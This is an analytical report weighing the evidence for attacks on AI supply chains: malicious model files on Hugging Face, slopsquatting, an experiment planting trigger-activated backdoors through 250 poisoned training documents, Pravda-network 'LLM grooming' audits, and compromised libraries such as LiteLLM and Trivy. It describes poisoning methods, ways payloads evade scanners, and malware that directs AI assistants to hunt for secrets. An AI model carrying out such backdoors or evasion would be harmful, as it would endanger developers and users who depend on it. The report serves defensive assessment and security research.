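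Others often leave out this limitation when they repeat the numbers. In January 2024 Protect AI, a company that sells security for AI software, reported that it had scanned more than 400,000 models on Hugging Face and found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's own checks had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) reported that the same 3,354 models "had malicious code", which is a much stronger claim.

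JFrog, the source for ANSSI's statement that a downloaded model can install a backdoor, published a smaller count. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports that JFrog flagged around 100 models. About 20% of them opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. JFrog acknowledged that other security researchers may have uploaded some of the models.

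Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports the largest scan. By 1 April 2025 the company had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models. That is about seven issues per flagged model, so citing 352,000 as the number of malicious models overstates even the number of flagged models about sevenfold.

Ali and Case ran four file-reading scanners on 10,000 models, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. They inspected those models by hand and confirmed eight, or 1.4%, as malicious. If the same share applied to Protect AI's 51,700 flagged models, about 730 would be malicious. This estimate is crude because Protect AI used a different scanner and different models, but it is probably closer to the true number than 51,700.

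| Scan | Models examined | Flagged | Called malicious after closer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, January 2024 | Over 400,000 | 3,354 | No figure |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 4.47 million versions | 51,700 | No figure |
| Ali and Case, sample | 10,000 | 565 | 8 |
| Ali and Case, main scan | 145,000 | Not comparable | 41 |

Ali and Case cite an older scan, done with a tool called MalHug, that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. That is about 13 per 100,000, compared with 28 per 100,000 in their main scan. The two scans used different methods, so the difference is not evidence that malicious models became more common.

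### Forty-one malicious models, mostly tests

For their main scan, Ali and Case built ModelShield, a program that avoids most false alarms by running the models. It loads each model in isolation, gives it a made-up input if necessary, and records the model's operating system activity, such as opening a file or a network connection. It reports a model only if this activity matches one of 195 harmful patterns and comes from the model rather than the surrounding software.

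The scan covered 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, all uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. All 41 malicious models were on Hugging Face, about four in every 10,000 scanned there. Thirty ran programs or commands on the computer, 14 opened or tried to open connections to outside servers, and some did both.

Yet Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Most of the others were probably researchers' tests. At least 33 have "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution) in their names, and one account uploaded nine of these. An attacker trying to infect data scientists would be unlikely to use such names. Some uploaders may have hoped for a reward. Axios reports that Protect AI had bought Huntr, a programme that pays people for finding security flaws in AI software, and a way to get a file past a scanner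 is the sort of flaw they could report.

One of the two malware samples was disguised as a version of the language model Qwen2. The model's weights should have taken up around 300 megabytes, but the file was about 10 kilobytes and only opened a reverse shell. The other sample was disguised as a small add-on for fine-tuning a model. It collected user names, system details and environment variables, which often contain passwords for online services, and sent them to outside servers.

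Even these two may have been tests. Ali and Case do not identify the uploaders, and the word "test" appears in one repository's name and in the other's account name. A researcher who wanted to prove that an attack worked might also collect a user name and send it to a server. But a careful researcher would not take strangers' environment variables or leave a working reverse shell where anyone could download it.

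Ali and Case found no malicious models on ModelScope or Kaggle, but they scanned too few to show whether criminals avoid those hubs. At Hugging Face's rate of two malware samples per 105,000 models, the 40,000 models from the other two hubs would contain 0.76 on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 47%. The absence of test files is stronger evidence of a difference, because at Hugging Face's rate for all 41 malicious models, including test files, the other two hubs would have had about 16 between them. Researchers evidently prefer to test their methods on Hugging Face, which inflates its count.

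Ali and Case continued to scan Hugging Face until 19 August 2026. They checked 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones. They called two of these real-world malware, bringing the confirmed total to four in almost five months. One of the two spawned command interpreters while it loaded, and the other stole credentials and opened a reverse shell.

The true number is probably higher, since ModelShield detected only five of the eight malicious models in the sample of 10,000. If it missed the same share in the main scan, that scan covered about 66 malicious models rather than 41. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight models, and the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 170.

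The scan may also overstate the danger to careful users. Ali and Case ran the models with PyTorch 2.4 and an older version, both from before the safer default. Some of the payloads they saw might fail with current software, though many companies do not update promptly.

### Downloads and victims

The 41 models had 424 downloads in total when Ali and Case detected them, and 35 of the models had none. The most downloaded, with 192, had a name that described it as a way to bypass scanners. The fake Qwen2 model had 108 downloads after three days, and the malware sample that imitated a fine-tuning add-on had none.

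These download counts don't measure the number of victims, because a download counts even if nobody loads the file, and many downloads probably come from programs that scan or copy everything new. One of the later samples, which posed as a small language model called MiniLM, already had 126 downloads when Ali and Case caught it within an hour of its upload. It is unlikely that 126 people had found an unknown model so quickly. Some of the people who loaded the fake Qwen2 model may have used an isolated machine. The rest would have noticed that they had no working model, but perhaps not that someone had entered their computer.

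When Ali and Case checked, Hugging Face's scanners had fully flagged six of the 41 models and partly flagged one. The company removed the fake Qwen2 model within two days of their report, but in September 2026 it still hosted 29 of the 41, including one of the two that Ali and Case call real malware. Its scanner had flagged that model, so visitors to the website could see a warning. Protect AI noted in 2024 that someone who loads a flagged model from a program gets no warning, and most developers load models this way.

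### From hosted models to Python packages

In the case that ENISA cites, researchers at ReversingLabs found malicious code in two PyTorch models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanners had not marked as unsafe. They reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face quickly removed them, according to CyberScoop.

It is doubtful whether these two models were meant to infect anyone. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the examined model looked like a proof of concept for a new method, but ReversingLabs later described both models as part of a malicious campaign that used pickle to distribute malware. If the case had ended there, "demonstrated" might have been the fairer grade.

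The attackers, or others who copied them, then used the technique on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where ReversingLabs says they targeted users of Alibaba AI Labs. This targeting is better evidence of malicious intent than the two hosted models. A Python package can already run code on the computer that installs it, so an infected model helps the attacker only by hiding the malicious code. A security tool that reads the package's Python code may ignore a large file of weights.

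ENISA mentions the case briefly but does not say that the known targets were customers of a Chinese company. Some of those customers may have been in Europe, but ENISA does not name any.

There are also signs of a larger campaign. According to a news article reposted on longform.social, the security company HiddenLayer investigated malware on Hugging Face and found six more repositories, under a separate account, with nearly identical code for loading it. HiddenLayer also found infrastructure shared with fake AI packages on PyPI and with misspelt packages on npm, the equivalent site for JavaScript. It considered the campaigns only "possibly linked", and a repost is a weak source, but shared infrastructure is less likely than a file called "poc" to come from researchers' tests.

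Planted packages were a problem long before anyone put malware in models. Boutemeur and colleagues report that Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, has used malicious npm packages that imitate legitimate libraries to get into developers' computers. They describe this under attacks on suppliers and not under AI, which seems right. An AI developer can fall for such a package, but so can someone who writes software for a bakery. (Attackers can also take over a genuine package, which gives them its existing users.)

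### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting depends on a coding assistant repeatedly inventing the same package name. Suppose a programmer asks for code that reads scanned invoices, and the assistant's code uses a library called "invoice-scan-tools", which does not exist. Normally, the installation fails and the programmer notices the mistake. But an attacker can ask the same assistant similar questions, note which invented names keep coming up, and publish malware under one of them so that the installation succeeds. If the assistant installed packages without asking, the programmer would not even have a chance to become suspicious of the name first.

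ANSSI claims that attackers already use slopsquatting. ENISA mentions the term more cautiously but relies on the same source, and neither agency names a malicious package or a victim.

To make a convincing case that an attacker exploited a package name suggested by a model, investigators would have to show that the model suggested the name before the attacker registered it. A plausible name on a malicious package is not enough, because attackers have long published packages under names that people might type by mistake. To establish harm, investigators would also need a victim who installed the package because of the model's suggestion. The best evidence would be the victim's conversation with the assistant, but few companies keep such conversations, and a programmer may not remember where a name came from.

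ANSSI's statement could be correct, but it is a single sentence that names no case. That is weak evidence for grading slopsquatting as "exploited somewhere", and the agencies' evidence supports only "hypothetical".

Malicious connectors would be a similar danger. An attacker could advertise an MCP server as a way to link an assistant to a calendar, then use it to secretly copy the data that passes through it. ANSSI's warning about MCP covers flaws in connectors, not malicious connectors, and Boutemeur and colleagues mention neither in their paragraph on AI as a target. The European reports discussed here therefore give no grounds for saying that attackers have used malicious connectors.

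### From a malicious file to a European victim

Malicious model files deserve the grade "exploited somewhere", even without ReversingLabs' case. Ali and Case found working malware on a public hub, and people had downloaded it. The grade does not indicate whether a European organisation lost anything.

To show that, investigators would need to find the model file on an infected computer and trace the break-in to the moment someone loaded it. This should be easier than proving that an assistant leaked a document, because the file stays on the disk unless someone deletes it, and many security products record which program connected to an outside server. The agencies already do this kind of investigation, so the lack of a published European case is moderately good evidence that such infections are uncommon among the organisations they serve. It is weaker evidence about small companies and individual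 developers, who experiment more freely with downloaded models and seldom call a national agency.

### What scans miss

Public scans cannot count attacks in private model collections. Hugging Face says Protect AI's scanner checks public repositories, but many companies keep their own collections of approved models. If an employee copied a malicious model into one of these collections, it would stay there after Hugging Face removed the original.

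Scans are also poor at finding attacks on a single victim. An attacker could pose as a recruiter, send an engineer a link to a model as part of a job test, and delete the model that evening. The 41 models in the main scan had been online for between six hours and 23 days when Ali and Case detected them. A scan might miss a model that is deleted within an afternoon, and such a model is the most likely to have been uploaded with a particular victim in mind.

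Attackers can also download the popular scanners for free and check a file against them before uploading it. ModelShield is harder to evade this way, but it cannot detect code that never runs during the test. Ali and Case acknowledge that it would miss a payload that waits for a particular input or a later date, or one written for Windows, since their test machines run Linux. They also excluded files larger than five gigabytes, and many of the most capable open models exceed that.

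None of these scanners looks for training-data poisoning either, so a poisoned model in SafeTensors format could pass every scan described here.

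## Experiments: poisoning a model through its training data

Scanners on public hubs do not look for training-data poisoning, so most of the evidence on it comes from researchers who poison their own models. ANSSI knows of no real incident, but it cites one such experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to poison a model, whatever the size of the training set.

### What the 250 documents did

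In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch and tried to plant a hidden behaviour in each. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the Alan Turing Institute, the AI company Anthropic and two universities. If the attack works, the model writes gibberish whenever a prompt contains a particular string of characters, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that trains on enough of these documents learns to write random tokens after the trigger.

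The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computation, though some of the smaller ones got half or twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times.

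Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that the next token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed, so the threshold for this attack is somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

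### Why a fixed number matters more than a share

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, Zhang and others showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of that data can plant hidden behaviours. If attackers always needed a share like this, large models would be protected by their size, because 0.1% of a huge training set would be impractical to plant.

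The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 each on average. The table compares this count with the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of the training data.

| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
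| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Hypothetical large model | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

If the number of documents needed stays at 250, a larger training set helps the attacker, because the developer has to collect text from more websites and the attacker has more places to plant the same number of documents. But the last row is an extrapolation. Its training set is nearly 60 times as large as any in the experiment, and the number needed might rise between those sizes.

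The clean text makes little difference, probably because the trigger hardly ever occurs in it. Each poisoned document teaches the model what follows the trigger, and nothing in the billions of ordinary documents contradicts that. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned documents.

If this explanation is right, the result does not carry over to subjects that the clean text covers well. For example, adding 250 articles that give a false account of the war in Ukraine may achieve nothing, because the training data also contains a vast number of other documents about the war.

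The number of poisoned samples required did stay constant for two other planted behaviours. In one test, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that it switched from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (trained it further on a much smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned ones required. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

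### What an attacker would still have to do

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past a crawler (a program that collects web pages) and then past the developer's filters. If the crawler collected one planted page in ten and the filters kept one in ten of those, the attacker would have to publish 25,000 pages to get 250 into the training set, which is still easy for anyone who can generate pages automatically. Getting past the filters may be harder than this suggests, since developers remove duplicates and low-quality text, and several hundred random tokens are plainly low-quality. A subtler attack would need documents that read normally.

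Attackers could also poison a model through Wikipedia, because many developers train on it. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set, far more than 250 documents.

The hidden behaviour would also have to survive later training. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the language switch gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether the gibberish attack survives the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive, so they write that they have not demonstrated a successful end-to-end attack.

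It is also unclear how much harm such an attack could do. A model that writes gibberish after a rare string of characters is a nuisance. A model that complies with harmful requests after such a string is more serious, but to plant that behaviour an attacker needs access to the fine-tuning examples, which developers choose more carefully than web pages. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write these examples, though they add that the feasibility of this is less well studied. They also do not know whether more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent misbehaving only in certain situations, would take more documents to plant.

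ANSSI's summary leaves out most of these details, including that the poisoned models produced gibberish and that the largest had 13 billion parameters. It does report that 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of the size of the training set. It also describes the experiment right after warning about false AI-generated text in training data. A reader could easily conclude that 250 false articles are enough to make ChatGPT repeat a lie, which the experiment did not test.

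### The Pravda network

The closest thing to a real-world case is a group of pro-Russian websites known as the Pravda network or Portal Kombat. VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had 193 websites, according to Riddle Russia. It has since grown to hundreds of sites that target more than 80 countries and regions, mostly with machine-translated material, according to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told a French parliamentary committee in May 2026 that Tigerweb, a Russian company based in Crimea, helped manage the sites (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2026).

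In 2024 the network published 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day. Some researchers think the articles are meant for machines to read. They call the practice "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with false content so that chatbots repeat it.

The content can reach a chatbot in two ways. A developer may collect it as training data, which would be poisoning if the operators had planted it for that purpose. Or the chatbot may find it through a web search while answering a question. The model then does not change, and its developer can simply block the site. ANSSI's phrase about injecting "false information" when people query a model fits the second route quite well.

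Claims about grooming can concern what the operators intend, whether their pages reach training sets or search results, or whether those pages change a model's answers. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The evidence of intent is mainly the network's behaviour. Few people would read 10,000 machine-translated articles a day, and the sites publish a directory of their pages, which makes the pages easy for crawlers to collect. But any website that wants visitors from Google publishes such a directory. The volume might also impress whoever pays for it, since Russian propagandists have often exaggerated their influence to justify their budgets.

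### What the chatbot audits measured

The best-known figure on effect comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes this as infiltration of the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests web search. Yet the headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presents the result as a finding about training. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned that the network was likely to be flooding training data. NewsGuard's percentage cannot confirm that warning, which is about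 exposure rather than effect.

A second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. It put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. Each chatbot was asked every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

- 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and about 14 of these came from Gemini.
- 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot.
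- Four answers (1%) used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Of the other 30 answers that cited Pravda, about two thirds warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation. About a third treated Pravda as one side in conflicting reports, which gives the site some credibility even without endorsing it.

The researchers attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects that few reliable sources cover. When only Pravda has published an obscure allegation, a search for it will return Pravda because there is little else to find. All 34 citations came in answers to very specific questions, 14 of them in answers to questions taken from NewsGuard. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers, and for counting some answers that had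 identified a claim as disinformation.

These criticisms of the 33% figure are serious, but the smaller audit has weaknesses too. Its 416 answers come from only 13 questions, and three of the four chatbots answered almost identically each time, so repeating the questions added little information. Different questions could have given quite different percentages.

Grooming and data voids also partly overlap as explanations. The researchers reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions. But a propagandist would find it easiest to influence answers on subjects that nobody else covers, and the researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially. So even when a data void explains why a chatbot cites Pravda, Pravda may still have published the article to groom chatbots.

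The audits mostly test search, because the chatbots were connected to search engines. A link to a Pravda article is good evidence that the chatbot found the article on the web, but almost no evidence that the model trained on it. The same applies to a later case reported in Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (2026). Mistral Small 3.2, a French model, supported a false story about President Zelenskyy and cryptocurrency mining, and cited an alleged investigation by r-FBI, a different Russian outlet.

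### Has Pravda reached the training data?

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines exposure more directly. DFRLab searched the Common Crawl archive, which many developers use for training, and found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release of about two billion pages, they would make up one page in 50,000.

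But 40,000 is also 160 times the 250 documents used in the poisoning experiment. DFRLab cites that experiment as evidence that so few documents can compromise "very large" and "highly capable" models, though a model with 13 billion parameters is neither by current standards. DFRLab also writes that only a full retrain can remove such content, whereas Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened the behaviour they had planted.

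To look for effects, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large raw model from Meta that continues a text instead of answering questions. Researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it reproduced the rest. They could not do this for Pravda, because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. Their tests on older material had mixed results:

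- The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
- It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
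- It did not reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, because most of the firms' pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl does not run. It did reproduce a press release that a Glassbridge site had published in plain form.

Exposure therefore does not guarantee an effect, as DFRLab acknowledges. The model memorised the RT article and not the Doppelgänger pages, perhaps because the article's text was repeated in the training data or because Meta filtered the pages out. Even the RT result falls short of successful poisoning. RT presumably wrote the article for human readers, and a model that can complete a propaganda article from its first sentence will not necessarily repeat the article's claims when asked about Ukraine.

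DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is too strong. Pravda pages are in an archive that developers use, and some developers have probably trained on them, but DFRLab's tests do not show that any model's answers changed as a result.

### How firmly European bodies state the risk

European bodies differ considerably in how firmly they describe grooming, and descriptions vary even within the same institution. VIGINUM, which knows the Pravda network well, is the most cautious. Its *Défis et opportunités de l’intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations* lists the pollution of AI models as a risk in the chapter on future developments. Dhiver told the committee that grooming was still relatively limited and would demand a major effort from attackers. She was more worried that the owner of a model might change it to favour certain views, and gave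 Grok as an example.

The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), is less consistent. Its yearly report on foreign information manipulation says Portal Kombat "is suspected of" grooming, but the foreword by Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, presents grooming as something operators are already doing. EUvsDisinfo, a website run by the same service, states that the Kremlin "is engaging in" grooming, which it defines as training models to reproduce disinformation.

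| Body | Wording | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI, February 2026 | False content generated by AI "could" pollute training data | Possible exposure, with no attacker needed |
| Dhiver of VIGINUM, at the Assemblée nationale, May 2026 | Grooming remains "relatively limited" | Limited attempts |
| EEAS, main text, March 2026 | Portal Kombat "is suspected of" grooming | Suspected intent |
| EEAS, foreword by Kallas | Operators flood the internet to manipulate models' results | Intent, stated as fact |
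| EUvsDisinfo | The Kremlin "is engaging in" grooming | Intent, stated as fact, with an effect implied |

The evidence best supports the wording in the main text of the EEAS report. The same chapter counts 147 incidents involving AI in 2025, up from 41 in 2024, but discusses these mostly as uses of AI to produce and distribute content, so the rise does not measure grooming.

Training-data poisoning gets the grade "demonstrated", for a few simple behaviours in models that researchers trained or fine-tuned themselves. Good evidence that Pravda's operators were aiming at training sets, even if they failed, would raise the grade to "exploited somewhere", but for now that aim is only a plausible suspicion. The case for "exploited somewhere" is stronger for false content that reaches chatbots through search, because the audits found chatbots citing Pravda. That case still depends on the operators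 having wanted chatbots, and not just people, to find their pages.

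## Case reports: compromised AI development tools

Attacks on the software that developers use to build AI products have several confirmed victims, while training-data poisoning has none. In 2025 and 2026, criminals repeatedly took over genuine, widely used libraries and tools and added code that stole passwords and keys. One of these campaigns led to a data breach at the European Commission, which CERT-EU helped to investigate. It is less clear how many of these cases were attacks on AI.

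### How one package reaches thousands of computers

Programmers build most software with other people's libraries, which a program called a package manager downloads from a public site such as PyPI. The package manager normally downloads the newest version unless a developer has pinned the library to a specific one. A company's build pipeline, the servers that automatically test and publish its software, may download libraries this way many times a day without anyone watching.

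An attacker who can publish one new version of a popular library can run code on thousands of computers within hours. To do so, the attacker needs the project's publishing token, a kind of password for uploading releases, or control of the pipeline that uploads them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) contrasts such attacks with most of the malware on the site, which arrives in new packages and runs only if someone installs it by mistake. Malware in a genuine package can also steal publishing tokens from the developers who install it, and the attackers can then use those tokens to take over the developers' own packages.

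The 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in their main scan had 424 downloads in total, while the infected versions of LiteLLM, an AI library, had more than 119,000 in about two and a half hours.

### What AI developers hold

Much of what the thieves took, such as keys to cloud accounts or access to private source code, would be worth stealing from any programmer. AI developers also hold keys to language models. Providers usually charge by use, so someone with a stolen key can run a model at the victim's expense or resell the access, a practice known as LLMjacking.

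LiteLLM is a particularly good place to look for such keys because it lets an application switch between models from different companies. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Sonatype, who pointed out that an attacker who compromises a package in this position can collect the keys without breaking into any of the providers. AI companies may also lose training data or details of their training methods. These are harder to sell than a cloud key, but a competitor might value them far more.

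### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a tool that helps developers build and test software, and it has no special connection with AI. An attacker exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows on GitHub, the site where it keeps its code, and extracted a token for publishing on npm. According to Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, the attacker then published infected versions directly to npm and left the source code on GitHub unchanged, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the infection.

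Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, reports that the Nx attack began at about 22:32 UTC on 26 August and that the infected versions were available for just over five hours. The malware put the stolen credentials in public repositories created under the victims' own GitHub accounts. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks, counts more than 1,700 affected users and 20,000 stolen files. The attackers also used stolen credentials to make at least 6,700 private repositories public.

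The case became known as an AI attack because the malware used AI assistants to search for secrets. If it found a command-line assistant from Anthropic, Google or Amazon on the victim's computer, it had the assistant look through the disk. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of its kind. By the definition used here, it was not an attack on an AI system, because Nx was not an AI product and the assistants were only a tool. The malware was already running on the computer and could have searched the disk itself.

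Some victims did not replace their stolen tokens. Datadog Security Labs reports that attackers used those tokens three weeks later to spread a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud through npm, and that the same group was probably responsible for both attacks.

### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run it in their build pipelines, where it can often read their passwords and keys. Aqua disclosed an attack on Trivy on 1 March 2026, then replaced its credentials over several days without cancelling all the old ones at once. Aqua thinks the attackers may have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy again. The group compromised programming tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March and published two infected versions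 of LiteLLM on 24 March.

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer believe that the attackers got in through Trivy, a scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the pipeline had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which also contained long-lived tokens for publishing LiteLLM, so Trivy could read these tokens even though it did not need them.

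The exact route is in dispute, though. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that, in the project's build logs, every sampled run between 19 and 24 March had installed a clean version of Trivy. The sample may have missed an infected run, or the token may have leaked another way. PyPI also traces the theft to Trivy, but it worked with LiteLLM on the response and may have relied on the company's account.

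The malware stole credentials and could download more malicious programs. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the company FutureSearch, was the first to report it, after it caused serious problems on his computer. If it had run without noticeable effects, it might have stayed on PyPI longer.

Dholakia and Jaff say that the infected versions were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. The download count favours PyPI:

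- People and programs install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions.
- In 40 minutes there would normally be about 68,000 installations, which is fewer than the 119,000 downloads of the infected versions alone.
- In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000, of which 119,000 is 46%. This agrees with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations simply fetch the newest version.

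#### How many victims?

The number of victims is lower than the 119,000 downloads, since one pipeline may download the same package dozens of times. By 1 April, the only company that had publicly confirmed it was a victim was Mercor, an American start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for AI companies. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) calls Mercor's statement the first official disclosure by a victim of the TeamPCP campaign.

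Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. It was in no position to check that figure, which made its own breach look less exceptional. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including source code, video interviews and passports. The attackers reportedly entered Mercor's private network with a stolen credential, which would mean that the infected library had only given them a way to get that credential.

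Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Fortune, reports that the attackers also obtained some customers' datasets are unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. If the attackers did obtain training data or methods, they took something from Mercor's customers that only AI developers have.

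Larger estimates appeared in August. Hudson Rock, a company that studies stolen credentials, linked a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that about 2,500 organisations were exposed but warned that exposure does not prove compromise, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. A key in the archive may have expired or been cancelled before anyone used it.

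ITPro says 434,000 build pipelines may have been exposed, nearly four times the number of downloads. This is possible because a company that keeps its own copy of PyPI packages can supply many pipelines from one download. CloudSEK may also have counted each run of a pipeline separately. Either way, the number would be a poor estimate of how many organisations lost data.

### The breach at the European Commission

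The infected versions of Trivy also reached the European Commission, through ordinary software updates. CERT-EU (2026) published a detailed account of what followed:

- On 19 March, attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. They searched for more secrets the same day and used the stolen key to create a new one, so that their access would be harder to notice.
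- On 24 March, the Commission's security centre received alerts about unusual activity and network traffic.
- On 25 March, the Commission informed CERT-EU and secured the stolen key.
- On 28 March, the extortion group ShinyHunters published the stolen data, about 340 gigabytes when uncompressed.

The account belonged to the service that hosts public websites under the europa.eu address. The stolen data relates to up to 71 of the service's clients, 42 in the Commission and at least 29 in other EU bodies. CERT-EU confirmed that the data includes names, user names and email addresses. It also includes nearly 52,000 files related to outgoing emails, most of them automatic notifications with little content. The attackers could have used the key to move into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that they did.

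CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy. The dates match, the attackers sought the kind of credentials that the infected scanner stole, and the Commission was running an infected version at the time.

Trivy is therefore the common source of the compromise of LiteLLM, an AI library, and the breach at the European Commission. The attackers had the Commission's key five days before they published the infected versions of LiteLLM, so they cannot have got in through LiteLLM. CERT-EU's account mentions neither LiteLLM nor AI. Hartman (2026), who logs the campaign for the SANS Internet Storm Center, accurately describes the Commission and Mercor as victims of it, but a hurried reader could conclude that an AI library had exposed the Commission.

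The breach qualifies for the grade "confirmed in an agency's own cases" because CERT-EU supported the Commission and examined the evidence itself. However, it was an attack on a web-hosting account through a security scanner, so it does not raise the grade of any threat to AI systems.

The Commission break-in provides some evidence about detection. The Commission noticed it after five days, and investigators could connect it to Trivy partly because Aqua had already published the details. If an EU institution had installed an infected version of LiteLLM and lost a cloud key, CERT-EU could probably have traced the theft in the same way. CERT-EU's silence on such cases is therefore somewhat more informative than its silence on hijacked assistants.

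### Mistral, May 2026

CERT-EU also publishes monthly briefs for officials, which are compiled from public reports and do not express its own position. Some items concern AI software. The March 2026 brief, for example, includes a report from the American agency CISA that attackers were exploiting a critical vulnerability in Langflow.

CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 26-06* (2026), which covers May, describes how TeamPCP infected more than 160 packages on npm and PyPI with Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that copies itself from one victim to the next). The victims include Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, whose packages are libraries that customers use to connect their software to its models. According to Mistral (2026), the attack began with the compromise of TanStack, another company's software. The worm affected a Mistral developer's device and led to infected versions of Mistral's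 libraries, but the company found no effect on its wider infrastructure.

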